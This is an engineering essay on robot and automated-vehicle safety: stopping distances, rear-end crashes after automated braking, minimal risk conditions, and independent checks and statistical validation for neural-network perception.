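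The distances in ISO 13855 are also limited in such places, because the standard covers only people aged 14 and over and does not account for running, jumping or falling. As the earlier examples showed, a distance calculated for a walking person is too short for someone who runs at the robot.

People in public places also bring objects that the usual test pieces do not represent. BSI's *Safety of machinery safety related sensors used for the protection of persons* notes that sensors there may have to detect wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands. A low scanner might detect a wheelchair's small front wheels but miss the footrests or feet ahead of them, depending on their height. The field would then have to extend farther to allow for the part the scanner misses.

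For robots in public zones, ISO 3691-4 refers readers to ISO 13482, a standard for personal care robots. A delivery robot can still use a certified scanner and protective field in public. But its designer has to show that the field works for children, people who are running and people using mobility aids, because a certificate based on trained adults in a warehouse does not cover them.

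## When stopping causes harm, and where to stop instead

A protective stop treats standing still as the safe state. This is usually right in a warehouse aisle, because a stationary robot cannot run anyone over. But on a road, the vehicle behind may not stop in time. Some robots fall over without power, and others stop where they block a route people urgently need.

### Cars hit from behind

Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, sorted 1,437 crashes of automated light vehicles that companies reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and June 2025. Rear-end crashes made up 31 percent, and in 97 percent of these, another vehicle ran into the automated one.

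Of the driverless cars hit from behind, 78 percent were stationary, 13 percent were moving at a steady lower speed and 9 percent were slowing down. Among those with a safety driver on board, 17 percent were slowing down. The stationary group presumably includes cars that had stopped only a moment earlier, so braking may have played a larger part than these percentages show.

Two crash reports reproduced by Platform Aeronaut describe Waymo cars that were hit from behind after stopping. In one, a Waymo in Austin moved off at a green light, then stopped because it had detected a possible emergency vehicle, and a pickup truck drove into it. In the other, a Waymo slowed to a stop before an intersection although the light had turned green, and a car hit it. Both Waymos were stationary at impact, but the drivers behind probably expected them to keep going.

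A justified stop can have the same result. According to a report copied by Platform Aeronaut, a May Mobility car was turning right when it braked for a pedestrian who had entered the crossing. The car behind sped up from 0.2 to 6.1 m/s in the next 2.5 seconds and hit the May Mobility car.

To tell whether automated cars are hit unusually often, researchers need to know how far the cars drive. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used Waymo's roughly 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes that a reasonable person would probably have reported to the police.

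In two-vehicle crashes, other drivers hit a Waymo from behind 13 times, or 0.26 times per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas and years was 0.43, which would give about 22 such crashes over the same distance. With so few crashes, the difference could be due to chance. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle only twice, which is a much clearer difference from human drivers.

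Waymo's overall crash rate was 68 percent lower than the human rate, but its rate of being hit from behind was only 40 percent lower. Being hit from behind therefore makes up a larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes. Unnecessary braking might explain part of this difference, but so might the fact that the driver behind controls the gap.

Teoh and colleagues could not break down the mileage by speed limit, which weakens the comparison. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

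### Braking for nothing

NHTSA has investigated several kinds of vehicle for unnecessary braking. The table combines counts from four NHTSA documents: *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), on Cruise; *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025); *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), on Tesla; and *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, on Honda. These counts can't be converted to rates per mile without mileage data.

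| Vehicles | Number of vehicles | Reports or events | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise driverless cars | 1,194 | 7,632 hard-braking events | 10, of which 4 caused injuries |
| Zoox automated vehicles | 258 | Only the crashes counted | 4, of which 3 caused injuries |
| Tesla Model 3 and Y, 2021–2022 | 695,000 | 25,900 reports | None identified |
| Honda Insight and Passport | About 295,000 | 475 reports | 3 alleged |

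Cruise's total includes every stop above a set deceleration, whether or not the car needed to brake, so it cannot show how often needless braking led to a crash. But all four of Cruise's injury crashes and all four Zoox crashes involved a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist, who has no bodywork for protection.

Cruise's recall notice gave three possible causes of the braking. The software may have responded falsely to something ahead, mispredicted the path of a road user close behind, or measured that road user poorly because it was so near. In the last two cases, braking is a particularly bad response because it closes the gap to the road user that triggered it.

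The Tesla complaints concerned cruise control and driver assistance. The car typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds on a fast road with nothing ahead, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. A car that loses 15 mph evenly over two seconds ends up 6.7 metres behind where it would have been. A driver following two seconds behind at 30 m/s starts with a 60-metre gap, so most of the gap remains.

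Tesla drivers usually cancelled the braking by pressing the accelerator, but a driverless car has nobody to do this. NHTSA closed the case in June 2026, citing the low hazard and the fall in reports to 19 in 2025, but said the closure was not a finding that no defect exists.

Honda's cases involved automatic emergency braking, which brakes harder. An NHTSA document copied by the car news site autoevolution lists 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents involving the CR-V and Accord that may relate to false activations. Many of these are owners' allegations, so the contrast with Tesla is suggestive at best.

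The risk also depends on what is following. CollisionWeek's *Autobrake Slashes Rear-End Crash Risk at Intersections with Red Light Safety Cameras* (2025) reports an IIHS finding that automatic emergency braking prevents some of the rear-end crashes caused by drivers who stop suddenly at red light cameras. Needless braking should therefore become less dangerous as more cars have it. The danger will fall much less when the vehicle behind is a motorcycle or a tram.

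### The Gothenburg bus

On 25 May 2026, a tram ran into the back of a self-driving bus in central Gothenburg, Sweden, about an hour after the bus began carrying passengers. The Machine Record's *A tram ran into the back of Vy's autonomous bus in Gothenburg*, an entry in an incident register, summarises the internal investigation by Vy, which ran the bus.

The safety driver of an automated bus braked lightly as an amphibious tour bus approached from the other direction. When the tour bus came near the middle of the road, the automated system braked hard, bringing the automated bus from 27 km/h to a standstill in 2.84 seconds. A tram following about 12 metres behind at 28 km/h was still moving at about 22 km/h when it hit the automated bus. Nobody was seriously hurt.

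The system braked for a real tour bus, not a false detection. It may have misjudged the bus's path, or it may have correctly kept a margin that a human driver would have given up. The published account does not show which.

BB.LV's *Not far gone* (2026) reports that a banner on the back of the bus warned drivers to keep their distance because the bus might brake suddenly. Vy's investigation found that the tram had probably followed too closely and that the bus's hard braking may have disrupted traffic. Karsan, which made the bus, blamed the tram's following distance and said the automated system had worked as intended.

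The Swedish transport regulator looked instead at the safety driver and found that the driver had not taken control in a critical situation, although driver intervention was one of the trial's main safety measures (magyarbusz.info, 2026). In early July, Ålandstidningen's *Självkörande buss krockade* (2026) reported that the regulator had withdrawn the permit. Västtrafik, the regional transport authority, later gave up the city-centre trial. Its project leader, quoted in Teknisk Ukeblad's *Göteborg gir opp selvkjørende buss*, called the traffic there too complex for current technology.

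To cancel the braking in time, the safety driver would have had to notice it, judge that the road ahead was clear and remember the tram, all in a second or two.

### How hard should the bus brake?

The recorded speeds can be used to compare braking rates. The bus slowed at about 2.6 m/s² on average and travelled 10.7 metres while stopping. If we assume that the tram started to brake after 1.9 seconds and slowed at 1.5 m/s², it would have hit the bus at 22 km/h, which matches the record.

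Now suppose that a person is standing in the road 15 metres ahead when the bus's brakes take hold.

| Bus's deceleration (m/s²) | What happens in front | What happens behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Hits the person at 18 km/h | Tram stops in time |
| 1.5 | Hits the person at 12 km/h | Tram hits the bus at 11 km/h |
| 2.0 | Stops 0.9 m short | Tram hits the bus at 18 km/h |
| 2.6 | Stops 4.3 m short | Tram hits the bus at 22 km/h |
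| 5.0 | Stops 9.4 m short | Tram hits the bus at 26 km/h |

No rate of braking avoids both collisions. If the person is certainly there, 2.0 m/s² or more is clearly better, because the bus protects its passengers and a pedestrian has no protection. Stopping only 0.9 metres short of the person is risky, however, because the tram may push the bus forward. Braking somewhat harder leaves a larger gap.

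The answer changes when the detection is doubtful. Compare 1.0 and 2.0 m/s², and let p be the probability that the person is really there. Braking harder brings on the tram collision whether the person is real or not, and prevents the pedestrian collision only if they are. If H is the harm of hitting the person and h the harm of the tram collision, harder braking is better when:

p > h/H

If a designer judges hitting the person to be ten times as harmful as the tram collision, the bus should brake harder once the estimated probability that the person is there exceeds 10 percent. In judging the harm of the tram collision, the designer has to include people on both vehicles, some of them standing.

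Earlier, gentler braking can avoid the dilemma. Under the same assumptions, the tram would have stopped in time if the bus had slowed at no more than about 1.2 m/s². To stop at the same place at that rate, the bus would have needed to start braking 1.7 seconds earlier. Detecting a hazard sooner therefore protects people behind the vehicle as well as those in front.

While a detection is still uncertain, the software can start by braking lightly, which also warns anyone behind through the brake lights. It could also slow the bus when another vehicle is close behind, because a slower bus needs less deceleration to stop in a given distance.

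### Bypassed safeguards

In a warehouse, an unnecessary stop usually wastes time, which gives people a reason to weaken the safety function. If a robot stops needlessly every ten minutes and a worker needs two minutes to walk over and restart it, the robot is idle for a fifth of the shift. Shortening the protective field saves that time immediately, while the injury that the longer field would have prevented might not happen for years.

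Bypassing safeguards can become routine. In 2006, the HVBG, then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, published a survey estimating that about 37 percent of safeguards on metalworking machines were bypassed permanently or some of the time. The figure is old and concerns stationary machines, so it gives little idea of how often people bypass safeguards on mobile robots.

A technician may see raising the number of scans that must agree from two to 16 as an ordinary adjustment, and it will prevent many needless stops. But with the scan cycle used earlier, the example robot will travel another 84 centimetres before braking. If nobody lengthens the field to match, the robot could hit people it would previously have stopped for.

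Switching off the protective field can easily outweigh the reliability of the equipment. Performance level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If workers switch off the field for one hour in a hundred, it is off for 10,000 hours in every million.

Locks and passwords make bypassing harder but don't remove the reason people do it. It is better for the robot to record what triggered each stop, so that someone can move the pallet that sticks out or change the route. Slowing down when something enters a warning field also avoids many full stops without removing any protection.

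### Robots that need power to stay upright

A humanoid that loses power falls, even if it was standing still. A 60 kg humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 metres up releases about 530 joules as it falls, almost eight times the energy of a 60 kg wheeled robot moving at 1.5 m/s. If it is 1.7 metres tall, it can hit someone up to 1.7 metres away, or farther with an outstretched arm.

If the robot is leaning five degrees when it loses power, it would reach the floor in about 1.2 seconds if it fell like a rigid rod. With power, it can use that time to take a step, widen its stance or crouch. Stopping safely therefore requires movement, and the robot's joints, balance sensors and computer must keep working until it has lowered itself into a position it can hold without power.

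A wheeled robot can brake as soon as it detects someone nearby, but a walking robot in mid-stride may have to put a foot down first, possibly closer to the person. Designers have to count this last step in the stopping distance and keep people out of the area where the robot could fall.

Existing standards leave a gap here. According to a proposal for a new standard, published by the British manufacturing trade association MTA, the industrial truck standard excludes actively balancing robots, the robot arm standards do not cover the risks of moving around, and the personal care standard does not cover industrial sites.

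ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, several stages short of a published standard. Work on a European version began in January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*. The draft covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. A planned second part will cover integrating them into particular applications.

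The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. Manufacturers will need other guidance for humanoids in shops or homes, where people are less likely to know that a robot might fall.

Wheeled robots without power can also be dangerous on a slope. On a 5 percent slope, with the rolling resistance assumed earlier, a robot without a brake would reach about 1.7 m/s after rolling five metres, slightly above the impact speed that Paez-Granados and Billard advise staying below. The spring-applied brakes described in the previous section prevent this if they can hold the heaviest load on the steepest slope in the building.

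### Stops that block the way

If the robot stops in a fire exit, those brakes make it hard to push clear. With its wheels locked and a friction coefficient of 0.5, a 600 kg robot takes a push of about 2,900 newtons to move, far more than one person can manage. With the brakes released, it takes about 120 newtons. Any robot that might block an escape route should therefore have a manual brake release, although releasing the brakes on a slope could set the robot rolling.

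On roads, a stopped vehicle can also cause harm by blocking emergency vehicles. In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026), an unofficial copy of a news article. The article adds that such delays rarely appear in federal crash data. A low crash rate therefore doesn't show that these delays are rare.

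NHTSA also examined Cruise cars that had become immobilised, and found no crashes or injuries in the incidents it reviewed. It judged that the risk depended heavily on where the car stopped and whether other drivers could see it.

A delivery robot that stops halfway across a road to avoid one danger exposes itself to another. On a road seven metres wide, a robot travelling at 6 km/h takes 2.1 seconds to get from the middle to the far kerb, so continuing is often safer than waiting unless something is directly in front of it. Before leaving the kerb, the robot should also check that it has enough time, battery charge and clear pavement to get all the way across; the robot in Tallinn should not have set off.

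### Choosing a minimal risk condition

A driverless car that cannot safely continue has to reach a minimal risk condition, and its designers have to decide in advance what counts as one in different places. A full stop in the lane may be fine on a quiet street but can cause a severe crash on a fast road.

Suppose a car stops in its lane beyond a bend, and a driver approaching at 110 km/h can see it only from 80 metres away. If that driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², they need about 113 metres to stop, so they hit the stationary car at about 77 km/h. Driving on for a few hundred metres, even with a damaged sensor, may be safer.

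The table compares four choices for a car travelling at 50 km/h. The last two distances are examples, since they depend on where the car can find space.

| Choice | Distance and time | Sensing still needed | Power still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once, at 7 m/s² | 14 m, 2 s | Little beyond wheel speed | Brakes, and steering to stay straight |
| Stop in lane, at 2.5 m/s² | 39 m, 6 s | Wheel speed and rotation, to follow a stored path; ideally a view ahead | Brakes, steering and a small computer |
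| Pull over 150 m ahead, averaging 30 km/h | 150 m, 18 s | A view ahead, alongside and behind | The above, plus the planning computer and motor |
| Continue at 20 km/h to a place 500 m away | 500 m, 90 s | The same views, plus a reliable position on the map | The same, for longer |

Reaching a better stopping place requires more of the car to be working. A car that has lost its main computer may only be able to stop in its lane, while one that has lost a single side camera may be able to pull over to the opposite side.

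If the car continues, it has to drive slowly enough to stop within the range of its remaining sensors. At 20 km/h, with a response time of 0.4 seconds and braking of 7 m/s², it needs 4.4 metres to stop. Even a sensor with a range of 10 metres leaves some margin for a standing person, though much less for a child running into the road.

A car that has pulled over can still be hit. Wiacek found that of the driverless cars sideswiped by vehicles travelling in the same direction, 43 percent were stopped, 24 percent were picking up passengers and 10 percent were parked. A car stopped half out of its lane may be at greater risk than one fully in it, because drivers will try to squeeze past.

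After an impact, the car should stay where it is, because pulling over could drag someone along, as happened in San Francisco.

### Stop paths computed in advance

A car cannot rely on its computer to plan a safe stop after that computer has failed, so the planner can prepare a stop path with each normal path, as in the Segway-type robot described earlier. The planner sends both paths to a separate controller, which switches to the stop path if no new plan arrives in time.

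The stop path goes out of date while the backup controller follows it. A stop in lane from 50 km/h takes about six seconds, and a pedestrian can walk nine metres in that time. The controller therefore needs at least one simple sensor of its own, such as a forward radar, so that it can brake harder if something appears ahead.

A car that follows a path without cameras or lidar also drifts. If its heading is off by one degree, it ends up 24 centimetres to the side after a 14-metre stop and 67 centimetres after a 39-metre one. Over 150 metres, the error would be 2.6 metres, most of a lane's width. The car can therefore stop in its lane by following a stored path, but it needs cameras or lidar to pull over.

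A planner can store more than one stop path, such as a hard stop for an obstacle ahead and a gentle one for a computer fault with a tram close behind. It can also mark places where a path may not end, including tracks, pedestrian crossings and the entrance to a fire station. Before the car enters such a place, its stored path ends short of the place. Once the car is inside, the path has to lead out the other side, which requires the motor and steering to keep working.

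Sensors and computers that draw one kilowatt use only 25 watt-hours in the 90 seconds of the longest manoeuvre in the table, though the motor needs its own supply. A second battery and separate wiring that the original fault cannot also disable are harder to provide. Without them, a short circuit that shuts down the main computer may also cut off the controller that holds the stop path.

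## Independent checks on learned perception

A prepared stop path protects people only if something triggers it in time. On many robots the trigger depends on a neural network, and nobody can yet prove how rarely a large network will miss a person. In *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) calculated how far small changes to an image could shift a network's output. Their example network only decides whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and they note that methods covering every possible input work only for small, simple networks. The calculation also assumes that the network reads the unchanged image correctly, so it could not show whether a network recognises a crouching worker.

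Engineers therefore limit the risk with measures outside the network. They can keep the network out of the safety function, let it drive the robot while a simpler system checks it, or allow it in the safety function based on statistical evidence.

### The case for each approach

If the safety function contains no neural network, the protective stop works however badly the network performs. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a small rover built this way. Its processor runs two isolated sets of software. One contains the neural network that steers, while the other reads the lidar, limits the speed and controls the motors. As an obstacle gets closer, the safety software caps the speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and finally stops the rover until a person confirms that it may continue.

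When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the software triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle. They also doubled the network's speed commands to imitate a cyberattack, and the caps still kept the rover safe as it drove through the corridor.

This approach suits slow robots best. A safety scanner that detects a leg at 9 metres would limit a car to about 35 km/h, even on a dry road with hard braking. The approach also doesn't protect against collisions with anything the scanner cannot detect, such as an arm above its beam.

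A separate check lets a faster vehicle keep using its perception network. The checker only has to catch one kind of serious error, so it can be simple enough to analyse mathematically. However, the vehicle will sometimes stop for things the network correctly ignored.

The argument for accepting statistical evidence is that every safety function sometimes fails, and performance levels already express this as a rate. On this view, safety should be judged by how often the whole robot injures someone, not by whether each part has been proven safe. If a network detects arms and carried ladders that a scanner misses, excluding it from the safety function could cause more injuries than its errors would. The weakness of this position is that it needs a lot of evidence.

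### How Perception Simplex works

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) adds a separate check to the Apollo driving software. While Apollo's neural networks drive the car as usual, a geometric algorithm called Depth Clustering searches the lidar data for anything that sticks up from the ground. The algorithm does not have to identify the object, because to avoid a collision the car needs only the distance to the object's nearest point and the stretch of road it blocks.

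The algorithm works through each vertical column of lidar points from the bottom up, treating the lowest point as ground. It calculates the slope from each point to the next. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm classifies the upper point as part of an obstacle.

On level ground, this always detects an upright obstacle that two neighbouring beams hit. Suppose the line from the last ground point to the first point on the obstacle slopes at angle α. The next point is directly above the first, so the slope there is 90 degrees. The slope changes from 0 to α and then from α to 90 degrees. These two changes total 90 degrees, so at least one must be 45 degrees or more.

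The software then compares the obstacles it has found with Apollo's list. If Apollo has missed one, the software calculates whether that obstacle could be in the car's path before the car can stop. If so, it overrides Apollo and applies the emergency brake.

The check covers only missed detections. Once Apollo detects the object, the checking software releases the brakes, even if Apollo then drives into it. Bansal and colleagues defend this by arguing that hitting a deer may be better than swerving into other traffic. But for the same reason, the check would probably not have prevented the Tempe crash. Uber's software tracked an object at the woman's position until the impact, so both lists would have included an object there.

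### From detection range to speed limit

The gaps between lidar beams widen with distance, so two beams are certain to hit an obstacle of a given height only within a limited range. The car must be able to stop within that range. Its speed limit comes from the same formula as for a standing person, with the distance set to that range minus a safety margin.

For an obstacle 0.75 metres high, such as the back of a saloon car, Bansal and colleagues calculated a speed limit of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h). They assumed braking at 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 seconds and a margin of 10 centimetres. These figures imply a guaranteed detection range of about 21 metres, although the lidar's nominal range is 100 metres. If the lidar's 32 beams are evenly spaced, neighbouring beams are half a metre apart vertically at 21 metres.

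The assumed delay is too short because the formula requires the worst-case delay, and the checking software alone took up to 48 milliseconds in the researchers' measurements. Adding the waiting times and the controller and brake delays from the earlier lidar budget brings the response time to about 0.32 seconds. The table shows the effect of this delay, weaker brakes and poor visibility. Its ranges for haze and fog use the researchers' rule of thumb that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth.

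| Condition | Guaranteed range (m) | Limit with 0.01 s delay (m/s) | Limit with 0.32 s delay (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, dry road | 21 | 17.7 | 15.5 |
| Clear, braking at 4 m/s² | 21 | 13.0 | 11.8 |
| Haze | 10 | 12.1 | 10.0 |
| Dense fog | 1 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

### Test results and needless stops

Bansal and colleagues first tested the geometric algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public dataset. Of the labelled objects, 7,565 posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison flagged 163 of these as missed, but the researchers inspected them by hand and found that the algorithm had detected them all. In most cases the label was larger than the real object or slightly out of place. The result is encouraging, but many of the 7,565 were presumably the same objects in successive frames, so the algorithm faced far fewer than 7,565 independent tests.

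The test also accepted distances that were too long by up to 10 centimetres plus 5 percent. At 21 metres, that allows an error of more than a metre, but the speed limit includes a margin of only 10 centimetres. With an error that large, a car driving at the limit could brake too late and hit the obstacle at about 14 km/h.

They then ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stationary vehicle at 5 to 40 m/s, starting 10 to 100 metres away. In a third of the runs, they deleted the vehicle from Apollo's detections. Below the speed limit, these runs had the same outcomes as runs in which the car braked from the start. Some of those outcomes were collisions, because a car travelling at 15 m/s cannot stop in 10 metres with these brakes. Above the limit, the car with the check had more collisions than the car that braked from the start.

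In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) measured how often the check stops a car needlessly. They made a driving network ignore a stationary obstacle and ran each version ten times.

| Version | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | Hit it in all 10 runs | Finished 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | Stopped in all 10 | Finished 1 of 10 |
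| Perception Simplex with lane data | Stopped in all 10 | Finished 7 of 10 |

Without lane data, the check made the car stop for most obstacles it would have passed safely. With lane data from the network, the car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane but only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane. The simulation ended as soon as the car stopped, so the results do not show how long it would have been stuck.

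Another way to avoid needless stops is to send the missed obstacle to the planner before braking becomes necessary. In a separate simulation, this let the car steer around the obstacle and finish 29 of 39 runs.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only obstacles that stand still or move away. If a pedestrian walks towards the car, the earlier formula reduces the clear-weather speed limit for the longer delay from 15.5 to 14.0 m/s.

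The lidar must also receive a reflection from every solid object within its range, so the check does not cover glass or very dark or shiny surfaces. Obstacles must be wide enough for a beam to hit them, which means about 17 centimetres at 75 metres for the lidar in Waymo's data. That lidar's lowest beam reaches the ground 6.7 metres away, so the car needs other sensors to detect anything closer, including a person lying against the bumper, as happened in San Francisco.

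### Margins calibrated on whole rooms

Mei, Dixit and colleagues, in *Perceive With Confidence*, give a statistical guarantee instead. They widen the boxes that a network draws around obstacles by a fixed margin, which they choose using conformal prediction.

The method sets its margin using 400 simulated rooms, each eight metres square with one to five chairs. For each room, it finds the smallest margin that makes the boxes cover every visible part of every chair from all the sampled viewpoints. The 60th largest of these margins would have been too small for about 15 percent of the simulated rooms, but the sample might have been unusually easy. The method therefore uses a larger margin of 0.75 metres, which by a simple calculation is roughly the 44th largest.

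With 99 percent confidence, the widened boxes will cover all visible obstacles in at least 85 percent of new rooms, so a planner that stays within the remaining free space will have collisions in at most 15 percent of rooms. This guarantee applies only to rooms like those in the sample, with nothing moving in them.

Each room's margin has to work from the room's worst viewpoint because the planner decides where the robot goes. Averaging over viewpoints instead gave a margin of only 5 centimetres. Giving the planner a stronger preference for moving closer to the goal then raised the share of rooms with a missed obstacle from 54 to 64 percent.

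A permanent margin of 0.75 metres would block many paths, but the blocked area shrinks quickly as the robot moves. The software treats a spot as occupied only if the widened boxes from every view so far include it. If each view's boxes cover the whole obstacle, their overlap does too.

The table compares two calibrated versions with one that sets each box's margin from the network's own confidence. Each faced 100 new simulated rooms.

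| Method | Rooms with a collision (%) | Rooms with a missed obstacle (%) | Goal reached (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin based on the network's confidence | 3 | 67 | 97 |
| Calibrated margin, 0.75 m | 0 | 7 | 90 |
| Network trained further on 200 rooms, margin calibrated on another 200, 0.64 m | 0 | 1 | 94 |

The calibrated margin therefore reduced task completion by 7 percentage points, and further training recovered about half of that. The size of the loss depends heavily on the shape of the obstacles. When the chairs stood at an angle, rectangular boxes fitted them badly and the margin grew to 1.10 metres. A network that maps occupied space without boxes reached the goal far more often in those rooms and still had no collisions.

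Mei and colleagues also tested the method on a four-legged robot in real rooms, with a margin of 0.73 metres. At 0.4 m/s, the robot avoided collisions in 90 percent of 30 rooms. At 1.5 m/s, it collided in 3 of 15 rooms and reached the goal in 8. Three collisions are more than the guarantee allows on average, but if the true collision rate were 15 percent, three or more would happen by chance about 40 percent of the time. The guarantee also did not strictly apply, because the real rooms contained four to eight chairs, more than most of the simulated ones.

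Calibration can even allow for a chair that the network misses completely, because a wide enough margin extends a neighbouring box over it. Such rooms need very large margins, though, so they may fall in the 15 percent that the method does not cover. Collisions in 15 percent of rooms would be far too many near people. Lowering this to one room in 1,000 with the same confidence would require at least 4,600 calibration rooms and the largest margin that any of them needed.

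### Slowing down when perception is uncertain

A wider margin leaves less room to stop, so the robot has to slow down. If the example robot detects a standing person at 2.1 metres and measures the distance exactly, it can travel at up to 2.0 m/s. With a margin of 0.75 metres, it has 1.35 metres to stop in, which limits it to 1.5 m/s. If poor light doubles the margin to 1.5 metres, the limit falls to 0.87 m/s.

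Uncertainty is hard to measure. The version of Mei and colleagues' robot that relied on the network's confidence missed part of an obstacle in two thirds of the rooms. If the network misses a person altogether, it draws no box around them, so there is no low confidence value to trigger a slowdown. Signals that still work when the network is wrong are safer, such as how far away the lidar still receives reflections from the ground, how often two sensors disagree and how old the latest data are.

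Braking ability can also be uncertain. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapts the check for air taxis, small passenger aircraft that land vertically. The control software continually updates its estimate of the deceleration the aircraft can achieve, and the limit on descent speed changes accordingly. A warehouse robot could do the same when its load or the floor changes.

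Slowing down delays a robot much less than stopping. A robot that halves its speed over a tenth of its route takes 10 percent longer. But it has to slow down before it reaches the difficult area. Slowing from 1.5 to 0.87 m/s at a gentle 0.5 m/s² takes 1.5 metres, plus 0.6 metres for the response time, so a robot that reacts only once inside a dark aisle will travel the first two metres too fast.

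### Thirty million hours without a failure

Suppose a designer wants to show by testing that a learned person detector fails dangerously no more than once in ten million hours, the boundary between performance levels d and e. If failures happen at random at a rate λ, the probability of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). For 95 percent confidence, this probability must be no more than 5 percent, so the test has to last:

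t = ln 20/λ ≈ 3/λ

| Target rate (failures per hour) | Hours needed with no failures | Hours needed with one failure | Time for 1,000 robots at 6,000 hours a year, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47 million | 5 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 470 million | 50 years |

For comparison, Waymo's roughly 150 million miles by January 2026 would take 10 million hours at an average of 15 mph. Strictly, the count of hours restarts whenever the developers retrain the network, and hours with nobody nearby add no evidence. If a robot meets ten people an hour, showing that it meets the target of one dangerous miss in ten million hours requires 300 million encounters without one.

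An independent check can make the test much shorter. Suppose the network misses a dangerous obstacle once in 1,000 hours, and the checking system misses no more than one in 10,000 of those obstacles. Together they miss an obstacle at most once in ten million hours. To demonstrate the checking system's miss rate, the designer needs to test it on 30,000 obstacles without a miss, which takes 3,000 hours if the robot meets ten an hour.

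This works only if the obstacles the network misses are no harder than average for the checking system to detect. To test that directly, the designer would have to wait for the network to miss 30,000 dangerous obstacles, which would take 30 million hours and so save no time. Injecting faults by deleting obstacles doesn't solve the problem, because the deleted obstacles are usually ordinary ones. A proof like the one for Perception Simplex helps because it covers every obstacle that meets its assumptions, including those the network is likely to miss.

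### Do two sensors fail independently?

If two sensors each miss 1 percent of people and their misses are independent, both will miss the same person about once in 10,000 encounters. A designer can test for independence by running both sensors together and comparing their detections with a reliable record of who was there. In 100,000 encounters, each sensor should miss about 1,000 people, including about 10 that both miss. If both miss 100 of the same people, some of the misses probably have a common cause.

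Weather alone can produce this pattern. Suppose each of two sensors misses 0.1 percent of people in clear weather and 10 percent in heavy spray, which occurs 5 percent of the time. Each sensor then misses about 0.6 percent of people overall. A designer who multiplies the two overall rates would expect both sensors to miss the same person about once in 28,000 encounters. They would actually do so about once in 2,000, even if they fail independently within each kind of weather.

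Tests reveal much less about rare failures. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue for validating a car's sensing with 100,000 hours of driving, based on two subsystems that each fail about once in 30,000 hours. If a third of those failures affected both subsystems, the car would lose both about once in 90,000 hours instead of once in a billion. Yet 100,000 hours of driving would have about a one in three chance of including no joint failure.

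Designers also have to look for common causes of failure, such as several detectors depending on one sensor. *HALO* (2025) describes a racing car that gets detections from geometric lidar clustering, a neural network and radar. The car's perception uses only lidar and radar data, so at least two of these three sources must share a sensor. In Nesti and colleagues' rover, the network steers by the same three lidar distances that the safety software checks, and the camera only reads a code at the end of the corridor. The network and the safety software could therefore both miss a glass door.

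Shared software causes the same problem. If one program cleans the lidar data for both detectors and deletes the points on a worker's dark jacket, both will miss the worker. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee no longer holds if the checking system uses the output of any program the main detector also depends on.

Bansal and colleagues let the checking system use lane data because neither lane detection nor obstacle detection uses the other's output. This is a weaker condition than statistical independence. In their test car, the same network detects both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. A dazzled camera could make the network miss a person and also misplace the lane, so that the checking system treats the person as being in the next lane and doesn't brake. They exclude such double failures from the guarantee and assume in their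 tests that the lane data are correct.

### Standards for learned safety functions

Standards for neural networks in safety functions are most developed for road vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. It does not cover warehouse robots.

For other machines, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), describes the risks and available methods. It distinguishes between using AI inside a safety function and using a conventional safety function to guard an AI-controlled machine, which is similar to the choice between accepting a network and checking it. Nemko, a certification body, notes that the report offers guidance and has no mandatory requirements.

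The requirements are meant to follow in a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists Part 1, which contains them, as a project that began in February 2025. Part 3 gives examples of use, and the comment period for its committee draft closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

The IEC 62998 series covers sensors that protect people, including new types and combinations that have no product standard of their own, so it is relevant to 3D cameras and to systems that merge several sensors. Anyone applying it still needs to show how often a learned detector misses people.

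Some 3D cameras are safety-certified. SICK's safeVisionary2, for example, measures distance by timing reflected light and is rated at performance level c. It responds to any object in its field and does not need to recognise a person. ISO 3691-4 requires level d for detecting people, so such a camera can add protection against raised forks and overhanging loads but cannot replace the safety scanner.

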